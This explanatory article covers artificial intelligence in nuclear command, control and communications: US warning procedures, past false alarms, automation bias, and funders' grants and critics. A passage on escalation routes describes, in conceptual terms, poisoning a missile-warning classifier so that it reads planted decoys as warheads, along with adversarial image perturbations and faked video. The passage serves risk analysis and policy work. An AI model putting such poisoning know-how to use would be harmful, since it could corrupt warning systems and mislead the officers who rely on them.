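# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control as a funding priority

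## How nuclear command and control works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, but modern artificial intelligence arrived later. Between 2023 and 2025, several philanthropic grantmakers argued that it creates a new and neglected risk of escalation towards nuclear war, and began to fund work on the problem. Some critics reply that people will keep control of the launch decision and that the danger is elsewhere. Others would rather the money went to arms control, talks between rivals or research on the effects of nuclear war. Much of this disagreement depends on which part of the system uses the software and how many minutes the people working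 with it have to think.

The American system is the one outsiders can follow step by step, because the United States publishes more about its system than other nuclear-armed states do about theirs. It must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report of a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, counts more than 200 separate programmes in the system.

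### From a missile launch to a launch order

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Every later step must happen within that time for the president to respond before the warheads land.

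Infrared satellites detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket motors. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of the system, puts this at one minute after launch in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England can confirm the detection only later, once the missiles have climbed into their view. The confirmation matters because US procedure calls for warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation, that the Pentagon closed its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves fewer sensors to detect an attack from the south.

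Officers then decide what the signals mean. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that combines their data, while US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* describe this division of responsibility and ask how he would keep warning from degrading under it. As officers grow more confident that an attack is under way, they move through a series of scripted conference calls. Early calls assess the warning data, and later ones bring in the president and senior commanders to decide on a response. Warning involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The Nautilus Institute (2026), summarising a redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, found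 that for attacks within a region the doctrine accepts some possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces.

If the warning holds up, the Pentagon's command centre connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and others. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications. Officers brief the president on strike options. Most come from prepared plans, but Strategic Command can also adapt options to the crisis.

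Nobody outside government knows exactly how long the president would have to choose. A Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* on nuclear command reports that analysts estimate less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair put it at roughly six minutes in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Both estimates assume a large attack with little notice. A missile launched from a submarine would leave less time, because the flight time is halved but the procedures take just as long. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds two further pressures: nobody can reverse the decision after the missiles leave, and if the president dies before acting, getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult.

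The president then authenticates the order by reading codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The codes prove only that the order comes from the president, and nobody else has to agree with it. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, stresses that no other official has a formal role in confirming the order, and that the launch protocol skips even the defence secretary.

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmit it over several radio and satellite paths at once. Launch crews check the order against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis estimate that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. A president can recall bombers, but nobody can disable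 a land-based missile in flight.

The hurry comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. The alternative is to retaliate after absorbing the attack, which requires nuclear forces that can survive it, known as a second-strike capability. American submarines at sea provide one. The missile silos, the bombers in their normal peacetime posture and the command network are much more exposed, and launch on warning would allow the silo missiles to be used before an enemy destroys them. The option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and the National Security Archive (2019) has traced how people, including some insiders, criticized it from the start.

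Lewis, an arms control scholar, uses "launch under attack" for firing while enemy missiles are still in the air; Hays uses it for waiting until the first detonations. Hays also notes that the United States plans for launching early, for waiting and for riding out an attack, and deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose. So the six or ten minutes are partly a matter of policy. Congress treated them that way when it ordered a study of how to give the president more time. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, cites the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said that longer decision time is one of the main benefits AI's supporters expect, but that governments could also get it by other means, some of them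 perhaps less risky.

### False alarms and the Perimeter system

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no launches. The response reached a threat assessment conference but did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

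In June 1980 American displays again showed incoming missiles. This time a faulty computer chip was putting the digit 2 where zeros belonged. The numbers changed without any pattern, and different command posts saw different totals. As before, the sensors had detected nothing.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the error came from the sensors. The satellite warning system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

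In both American cases, the computers that processed and displayed the warning were at fault, and officers resolved the error by checking the raw sensor data. Petrov could not do this, so he relied on his judgment of how a real attack would look. An AI system that combines the sensor feeds would operate at the same stage where the 1979 and 1980 errors arose. Officers could still check it against independent evidence only if that evidence reached them by a separate route.

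Two years after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system designed for the opposite failure, in which an attack killed the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. Former Soviet officers and designers later described how it worked. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire a set of command rockets. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version with no crew but decided against it.

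Perimeter had what is now called a human in the loop, meaning that an action could not proceed until a person approved it. Yet the people in that bunker would have known little about the outside world beyond what the equipment showed them. The technology was also simple by present standards, since it checked a few fixed conditions and did not learn from data.

### Where AI fits on the chain

The term "AI" covers at least three kinds of software. Rule-based systems, the oldest kind, follow if-then instructions that people wrote. An engineer can trace such a system's output back to a rule, although a long program can still behave unexpectedly. Machine-learning systems find patterns in large sets of examples, so nobody writes the rule that classifies a given heat signature as a missile. They can fail when real conditions differ from the training examples, or when an enemy has tampered with the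 data. Large language models are machine-learning systems trained mainly on text that generate text in reply to a request. They could summarise intelligence, draft scenarios or propose courses of action, but they can also produce fluent statements that are false.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment goes through a formal certification meant to show that it performs exactly as intended, even in an extreme crisis. In the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Tom Weis and Alice Saltini warn that the newest reasoning models cannot be tested once and then deployed forever, because their answers are probabilistic. Data is also limited. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches but no large nuclear attack, and no record exists of how leaders behave during one. Machine learning therefore has far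 more data to work with in interpreting sensor readings than in supporting a president's decisions.

The table lists the main places where AI could enter the American system. "Decision support" means software that sorts information, predicts outcomes or proposes options for a human who makes the decision.

| Function | What AI could do | Public evidence in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separate missiles from debris, sunlight and other clutter | Automated since the early radars; the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for picking out missile tracks (Hays) |
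| Data fusion | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence feeds into one picture | Rule-based software in use for early warning (Federation of American Scientists); AI-driven fusion is a stated Pentagon aim |
| Attack assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Analysts' proposals; no public confirmation of machine learning in this role |
| Planning and decision support | Model an adversary's reactions, suggest or adapt strike options | Analysts' proposals, plus general statements by Strategic Command |
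| Communications | Detect jamming and reroute messages | Analysts' proposals; a planned satellite network leaves room for AI |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Workshop participants thought it useful and low in risk |
| Cyber defence | Find and contain intrusions faster than staff can | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA is developing autonomous defenders for critical military networks in general |

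Specialists broadly agree about the two ends of this list. Few object to software that predicts when a generator needs replacing, and few want software that authorises a launch. They agree less about the functions in between. Participants at the 2025 workshop counted early warning among the lower-stakes functions, at least while rule-based programs do the work, and considered planning, targeting and decision support riskier. Hays puts automated threat assessment in his highest risk category when it relies on opaque models and shortens the time people have to think. The two positions are compatible if the risk depends on the kind of software and how its output is used. In that case, early warning as a whole can't be classed as safe or dangerous. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a reason not to treat it as routine.

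In every row where a person reads the output, that person may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, applies the idea to decision-makers under stress, who may trust an advanced computer more than themselves. People who distrust a system may instead ignore a correct warning. Both errors can occur with a human formally in the loop.

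Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving more time for discussion among more people. Some workshop participants feared that quicker analysis might instead encourage quicker decisions by both sides in a crisis. According to the participants' report, the benefits have not been tested against other ways of gaining time.

### What the United States says it is doing

Strategic Command has described its use of AI in increasingly firm language. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command "will use" AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to move towards adopting it in "the nuclear systems architecture", and promised that a human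 would stay in the loop. In March 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it analyse vast streams of data.

These statements do not establish whether any machine-learning system plays a part in missile warning or in the options that reach the president. Cotton's 2025 testimony described a plan and acknowledged a gap still to bridge, though the Carnegie Corporation of New York reported it as something the command was already doing. Correll's statement confirms that Strategic Command's headquarters now uses AI, but does not specify which work it is used for. His written answers to the Senate list six responsibilities for the command, including nuclear command, control and communications, non-nuclear strike, and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. He also tied the remark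 to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which fits use by staff analysts at least as well as use by officers watching for missiles.

The workshop report states that the United States already uses "classic", rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. Military commands have also used narrow AI tools for years on signals intelligence and warning data. According to the report, the government is probably exploring machine learning for these systems, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI such as language models. This is the best public description available, but it comes from an unclassified discussion, so readers cannot check it against system documents, and it predates Correll's statement by nine months. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit US policy decision to put AI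 into the critical decision points of NC3.

Modernisation makes the question pressing. Many NC3 components date from the analogue era, and the government has to keep them running while it builds their digital replacements. The March 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives a ten-year estimate of $946 billion for all US nuclear forces, including NC3. Much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI. The workshop participants saw the resulting delay as an opportunity, because designers can still decide where AI belongs before the new systems are in place. Designers are already making some of these choices. The Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites, which should replace the current nuclear communications satellites in the 2030s, have a modular design intended to accommodate AI later.

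AI may also enter nuclear command and control through conventional military systems. The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control project is linking sensors, weapons and command posts across all the armed services, and relies on AI to fuse data. The project serves conventional operations, but Hays considers its tools directly relevant to NC3. Nuclear and conventional forces already share some equipment, including the secure satellites that would carry a nuclear order, which mostly carry conventional traffic. An enemy who attacked these satellites to disrupt a conventional campaign might appear to be disabling the American nuclear deterrent, and the United States might respond as if that were the aim. That would be inadvertent escalation, a step towards wider or nuclear war that results from an action not intended to cause it. Shared software could create the same ambiguity,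 since a cyberattack on a conventional network might reach nuclear functions that the attacker did not know were there.

### Russia and China

There is much less public evidence on Russia. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, which suggests that Russia still uses the older kind of automation but doesn't show whether it uses machine learning. In a report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kimball, Russia said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. That is a statement of policy and gives little indication of which tools inform that judgment.

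Claims about AI in China's nuclear command system are mostly inference, and none of the evidence here shows that China has put machine learning into it. Specialists at the 2025 workshop described a military that wants "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that little information is public. They saw a motive for China to use AI. If American AI gets better at finding mobile missiles in satellite images, China has reason to worry about the survival of its forces, and might use its own AI to track the searchers and hide from them. The specialists were less sure that the leadership wants to rely on AI, because Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself and would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgment.

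Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, also among the experts the Carnegie Corporation consulted, are sceptical about the whole field. They see little evidence that any nuclear-armed state has significantly changed its strategy because of the past decade's technology, and a great deal of over-promising by companies and militaries. But software can spread through warning centres and planning staffs without a change in strategy, and rivals can suspect each other without proof. According to the workshop report, the United States and China each already assume that the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes, and a state that expects the worst may come to believe its adversary has connected its early-warning systems directly to launch.

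## The grantmakers' case for funding work on AI in nuclear command

The case for funding this work comes mainly from four grantmakers. Founders Pledge is a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, and Longview Philanthropy runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Both look for neglected problems where extra money could prevent a great deal of harm. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy and also makes grants. The Carnegie Corporation of New York has funded work on nuclear dangers since the early 1980s.

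Founders Pledge's 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* covered military AI in general. It argued that the largest organisations working on "killer robots" had concentrated on humanitarian harm and left the strategic risks to a few poorly funded researchers. The strategic risks it meant were faster decisions, automation bias, complex systems prone to accidents, and military competition over AI. Its examples included early warning and decision support. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, which announced a fund that would act on this research, names weaknesses in NC3 as an emerging threat.

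Ruhl (2023) was more guarded in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors that he wrote for Founders Pledge. He thought that well-managed AI might improve threat assessment, reduce accidents and give leaders longer to decide, but he also described how it could generate false warnings. He noted that a technology that could raise the risk of war will not necessarily do so. He mainly advised donors to fund what Founders Pledge calls "right of boom" work, which tries to limit or end a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off.

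The Future of Life Institute took a harder line that November. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) asked the United States to prohibit AI in the highest-risk military decisions or constrain it very tightly. They wanted meaningful human control at every step, because a person brought in only at the end may have little left to decide. They also asked the United States to renounce first strikes, improve its crisis hotlines and fund research on managing the risks of AI in NC3.

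The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, accepts AI as decision support under certain conditions. Under the framework, officers should have another source to compare with any probabilistic AI that helps detect threats, and no data connection should link the launch command to the warning and decision-support systems. The framework grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a dialogue among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which the institute supported and which ran from January 2022 to December 2024.

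Longview began with a grant to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works with both Silicon Valley and the national security establishment. According to the institute's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), the project would explore how militaries will integrate advanced AI into NC3 and look for common ground on the risks and opportunities. Carnegie Corporation of New York followed two months later with its *Call for Proposals* (2025), which sought proposals on how AI, space, cyberspace and quantum technology could each increase or reduce the risk of a nuclear crisis.

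These funders do not all want the same outcome. Chaudhry and Klein wanted to keep AI out of the most dangerous functions. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose project Longview funds, wants AI to enter NC3 safely while nuclear deterrence stays effective. A donor who agrees with Chaudhry and Klein could reasonably object to the Longview project, because good testing standards would make AI in NC3 both safer and easier to approve.

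### The argument and its premises

None of the four set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, their published reasoning has five premises:

1. Nuclear-armed states are bringing AI into their command systems, or preparing to.
2. This can cause escalation even if a person approves every launch.
3. Few people are working on the problem.
4. Rules are easier to shape before the new systems are fixed.
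5. A small circle of officials and advisers makes nuclear policy, so modest grants can influence it.

The funders know less about adoption than some of their announcements suggest. Carnegie relied on General Cotton's 2025 Senate testimony, which described a plan. Chaudhry and Klein wrote only that some defence agencies had considered using AI in nuclear decisions. When the Future of Life Institute presented its 2025 framework, it acknowledged that AI was not then used in the actual command functions. After holding a workshop for policy, military and technology specialists in April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that even the scope and scale of AI integration with nuclear weapons still needed substantial study.

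James McKeon, who runs nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, argues for funding research partly on the grounds that nobody knows how AI will complicate nuclear command systems and much of the relevant information is inaccessible. That is a fair reason to study the subject, but it gives less support to any particular rule, since whoever writes the rule has to know which function to restrict.

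Founders Pledge argued in 2022 that few people do this work. It said that the field lacked talent as well as money, and that attention was going to a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which it considered less achievable than other measures. Carnegie Corporation of New York later put more weight on skills. It approved a training programme in December 2025 on the grounds that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical fluency to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control, according to *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, its record of grants to that organisation.

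Critics doubt that the field is so empty. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists organizations that have already paid for research on AI and nuclear weapons, including the US Departments of Energy and Defense, the AI company Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and Open Philanthropy. The list shows that funders know the subject well, but not how much they spend on it or whether any of them funds work on the narrower area of NC3.

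The argument about timing depends on the modernisation of American NC3, which is still under way. When Longview renewed its grant to the Institute for Security and Technology, the institute's head, Philip Reiner, said that AI is advancing faster than the Pentagon can buy it, and that governance and testing standards are not keeping up with adoption. The institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that no existing framework credibly covers the certification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable whose participants saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks.

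Reiner's point about speed is also a reason for caution about early rules. If purchasing takes years, the model eventually installed in a warning centre may work quite differently from those today's experts have in mind. Early rules would stay useful longer if they dealt with functions and evidence, such as the requirement for an independent second source, rather than a particular kind of model.

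Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes nuclear policy as the work of a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers. Longview tries to influence them by funding research that produces proposals ready for use when a political opportunity arises, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for experts who may later work in government. Founders Pledge had made similar recommendations in 2022. It suggested concentrating on the states most likely to use military AI, perhaps beginning with bilateral talks, and working on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* adds that officials may be more willing to act on military AI than on AI safety in general, because military AI bears directly on US national security.

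In *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 look back at Founders Pledge's military AI report, research director Matt Lerner also writes that the organization helped fund US-China dialogues on AI before Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024. He describes that commitment as the product of years of patient work. The dialogues came first, but Lerner does not trace any idea or wording from them to the two presidents, and both governments had their own reasons to make the statement. Testimony from officials who took part in the dialogues or drafted the statement, explaining what they took from the talks, would help show whether the grants contributed.

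In his guide, Ruhl uses an older precedent, Cooperative Threat Reduction, to illustrate how donors can draw government money towards a neglected problem. Under that programme, the United States helped secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. But the successor states needed foreign help and had reason to let Americans in. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group list secrecy, mistrust and fear of losing an advantage among the obstacles to any agreement on AI in NC3.

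### How escalation could happen with a person approving the launch

Much of the case rests on the claim that human approval is not enough. Rautenbach (2022) worked out the reasons in detail in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, which he wrote as a summer research fellow in Cambridge. He discussed the work with Ruhl and with Matthew Gentzel, who later helped to run Longview's nuclear programme.

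Suppose the false alarm of November 1979 happened again, but this time the warning came from a machine-learning system that had been right in every test for ten years and now gave a 98% chance of a real attack. Officers could still check the raw satellite and radar data, as officers did in 1979. But they would have less reason to doubt the warning, and they could not work out in the minutes available how the system had reached it. Rautenbach cites psychological research which found that people are slow to trust an algorithm, but once it has proved reliable, they keep trusting it even when evidence suggests it is wrong. A long record of accuracy could therefore make a rare failure more dangerous, although a system with fewer false alarms would also give people fewer chances to make this mistake.

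Chaudhry and Klein go further and say people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's report of an enemy launch, whether or not it was correct. The history described earlier does not support so strong a claim, since officers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 rejected their computers' warnings. Rautenbach uses those incidents more carefully, arguing that open distrust of computer warnings has helped prevent accidental war. He worries that better software will reduce that distrust.

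Speed is harder to judge because it can help or harm. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group accept that faster analysis can give people more time to think. But they argue that this benefit disappears when both sides try to be faster, and that each may then leave more decisions to machines. Chaudhry and Klein use the term "artificial escalation" for the extreme case, in which each side's software responds to moves that the other side's software proposed.

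In a naval standoff, one state's planning tool might recommend moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons as a precaution. The other state's software might classify the movement as preparation for a launch and recommend putting bombers on alert, which the first system would then treat as further evidence of an attack. Officers would approve every step, and each step would look sensible on its own. Leaders could lose the hours or days before any launch when they would normally stop to ask what the other side meant, even though AI does not shorten a missile's flight.

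Ruhl worries most about errors in unfamiliar situations. He distinguishes tactical warning, which reports that an attack has begun, from strategic warning, which reports that one may be coming. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to automate part of strategic warning with a programme called RYaN. It collected supposed signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks and the whereabouts of leaders. According to one account Rautenbach quotes, the programme used about 300 operatives to track 292 indicators and a primitive computer to assess whether the Soviet Union should strike first.

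A modern version could handle far more information, but without a real attack to learn from, its designers would have to rely on simulations based on their own assumptions about how an attack would begin. Rautenbach adds that a classifier can be wrong with great confidence. For example, a program trained only to recognise dogs may identify a cat as a corgi with 99% certainty. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an unusually realistic exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear attack. A system that had learned from routine exercises might well have labelled it preparation for war.

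People disagree about whether anyone would act on such a forecast. At workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, participants found it hard to believe that a state would launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack based only on an algorithm's forecast. They expected leaders to wait for satellites or radars to detect something. But Rautenbach argues that leaders in a crisis may be impatient and may have come to trust the system almost without question. He also points out that a state that waits for missiles to appear on radar gains nothing from a forecast meant to give earlier warning. The workshop participants seem right about a deliberate first strike, but a government could respond to a forecast in smaller ways, such as dispersing its missiles or raising its alert level, which could frighten the other side.

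An enemy might also cause the error on purpose. Rautenbach reproduces a well-known demonstration in which changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier misidentify a picture. Chaudhry and Klein worry about data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the examples from which a system learns. An attacker might train a missile-warning program to treat a certain pattern of decoys as warheads, then release the decoys during a crisis. The program would report an attack with high confidence, and its operators would see no sign of a malfunction.

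Chaudhry and Klein also warn about faked video. If a convincing recording seemed to show an imminent nuclear attack, they argue, leaders might not have time to check it and might respond with nuclear weapons. This is less plausible than poisoned warning data, at least for the United States, whose procedures call for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. But a fake could still persuade leaders to expect an attack, so that they interpret an ambiguous sensor report as one. This danger would exist even if no nuclear command system contained AI, and rules about NC3 would not prevent it.

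The last route is the ambiguity created when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment or software. If both used one program to combine satellite images, an enemy that corrupted it to hide its ships in a regional war would also blind part of the nuclear warning staff. Chaudhry and Klein want strict auditing of military AI in general because a failure in a conventional system can lead to a nuclear crisis.

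Shared software could also weaken the two-sensor rule. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single fault could produce two warnings that agree. The 2025 framework suggests redundant algorithms trained on different data, which would help. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists an October 2026 grant of $70,000 for work on a related problem, assessing whether an independent centre could supply neutral evidence about satellite incidents that a government might mistake for an attack on its nuclear command system.

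All of these examples are hypothetical or based on older technology, and how worrying they are depends partly on how close earlier incidents came to war. Rautenbach cites the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who counted 37 episodes between 1945 and 2017: 25 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. Tertrais thought the people in charge had been prudent and the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Rautenbach is more worried, but agrees that luck alone cannot explain why so many episodes passed without a nuclear attack. If he is right, the funders' case depends less on machines making mistakes, which they have always done, than on whether AI weakens the habits that caught those mistakes.

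### What the grants pay for

The table lists the grants whose published purposes most directly concern AI and nuclear decisions. It draws on the announcements already mentioned, the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) and Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*.

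| Date | Funder | Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | Future of Life Institute, with others | Normandy P5 Initiative | Expert dialogue among the five permanent Security Council members, increasingly about AI in NC3 | Not stated |
| September 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Federation of American Scientists | Workshops, fellowships and research on AI and several global risks, nuclear weapons among them | $1.5 million |
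| November 2024 | Longview | Institute for Security and Technology | Research and wargames on how advanced AI may enter NC3 | Not stated |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | Ending a nuclear war, including "dead hand" systems and the effects of AI agents | $400,000 |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Adding advanced AI to training for arms control experts | $100,000 |
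| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Arms Control Association and two partners | Practical safety recommendations for AI and nuclear operations | $500,000 |
| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Rhode Island School of Design | How new technologies affect nuclear decisions and escalation in a crisis | $500,000 |
| December 2025 | Longview | Institute for Security and Technology | Four working groups on competition, views from other countries, technical trends and norms | Not stated |
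| December 2025 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Institute for Security and Technology | AI training for 25–30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year | $400,000 |
| October 2026 | Founders Pledge | Asilomar Dialogues, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute | Annual dialogues, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises on AI and nuclear risk | $100,000 |

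Only some of this money is strictly for NC3, including both Longview grants and Carnegie's grant to the Arms Control Association. The Federation of American Scientists' $1.5 million must also cover biology, cyber security and autonomous weapons. The grant on ending a nuclear war mainly supports the right-of-boom work that Ruhl recommended, though Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that the project includes changes to command and control systems.

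The last grant in the table appears to follow from an April 2026 conference at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 experts discussed AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles the organisers adopted.

The funders' other choices give some idea of how they rank the problem. Of the seven projects that Carnegie chose in October 2025, AI appears in the stated purpose of only one, the Arms Control Association's. When several funders formed a consortium, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced a first call for applications that put emerging and disruptive technologies first in its list of topics. Yet none of the eight consortium grants in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)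 is for work on AI in nuclear command, though one, to Search for Common Ground, is for a project that uses AI agents to simulate escalation.

*AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) calls AI in NC3 the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Garcia wrote the chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, which has since joined the consortium. The grants, however, suggest that funders regard AI in NC3 as one nuclear problem among many.

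### How new the risk is

Carnegie's history is good evidence that the concern predates the grants of 2023–2025. Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?* (2015) reported that Carnegie had given $3 million to six teams studying new technologies and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2016) named artificial intelligence in its first sentence. Carnegie asked which new technologies would shorten the time for decisions, undermine command and control or make inadvertent war more likely, and also invited proposals arguing that people had exaggerated the threat.

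Other researchers were asking the same questions. RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green followed in 2019 with *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a paper on autonomous systems and AI that Chaudhry and Klein cite in their first footnote. Rautenbach took his definition of automation bias, and much of what he wrote about opaque systems and missing data, from the Stockholm institute's 2020 report. By the time Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute made their recommendations, specialists knew the main ways AI could cause escalation inside NC3.

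Even some of the people and recipients were the same. Carl Robichaud ran Carnegie's nuclear grants in 2015 and directed Longview's nuclear programme when it made its 2024 grant. The Institute for Security and Technology, which received that grant, had worked on AI and national security since 2017 and had received Carnegie money in 2021 for a project on technology and nuclear stability that included command and control. When Robichaud announced the Longview grant, he acknowledged that everyone had heard the familiar appeals for more research and confidence-building, but he thought this project was different because it would develop concrete steps.

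The funders' better reply is that the technology and its use have changed. In 2022, Rautenbach was writing about programs that would classify sensor data or forecast an attack. A language model can also generate the assessment and a case for one of the options, so a leader's trust in the model could affect the whole briefing. In Carnegie's collection of expert views, Weis and Saltini add that the newest reasoning models can do very well on standard tests and still fail in use. They consider the methods for checking such models immature.

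The early recommendations gave this change little weight. Chaudhry and Klein wrote a year after ChatGPT's release but mentioned language models only as a source of disinformation. The argument that these models pose a distinct problem inside NC3 is clearer in the work Carnegie funded in 2025.

Official statements have also changed. By 2019 General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, had said that AI "can play an important part" in modernised nuclear command. Admiral Correll's testimony of March 2026 went further. Even without details of where the command uses AI, this shift gives donors a reason to act sooner than they would have in 2016. The problem was already known, however, and a grant that only listed the dangers again would add little to the work Carnegie and others had already funded.

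## The view that the launch decision is safe and the danger lies elsewhere

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work comes from people who agree that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that researchers and funders had fixated on a machine that launches nuclear weapons, which no government would allow, and had neglected the ways AI could lead people to launch them. Military supporters of AI believe it would make warning and command safer. Other critics expect the worst effects from systems outside NC3, such as software that tracks submarines or sorts intelligence. Few of these people would stop funding the whole subject, but most would fund different work within it.

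### Why leaders would keep the decision

Singer's main reason for expecting leaders to keep the launch decision is political. People who reach high office trust their own judgment, and they would not let software pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on nuclear war. A president who proposed handing that decision to AI would also face a hostile public. Singer reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers have even less reason to give up the decision. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the power to order a launch. Singer adds that a machine would have no past nuclear wars to learn from, and that an enemy could manipulate the data it reads.

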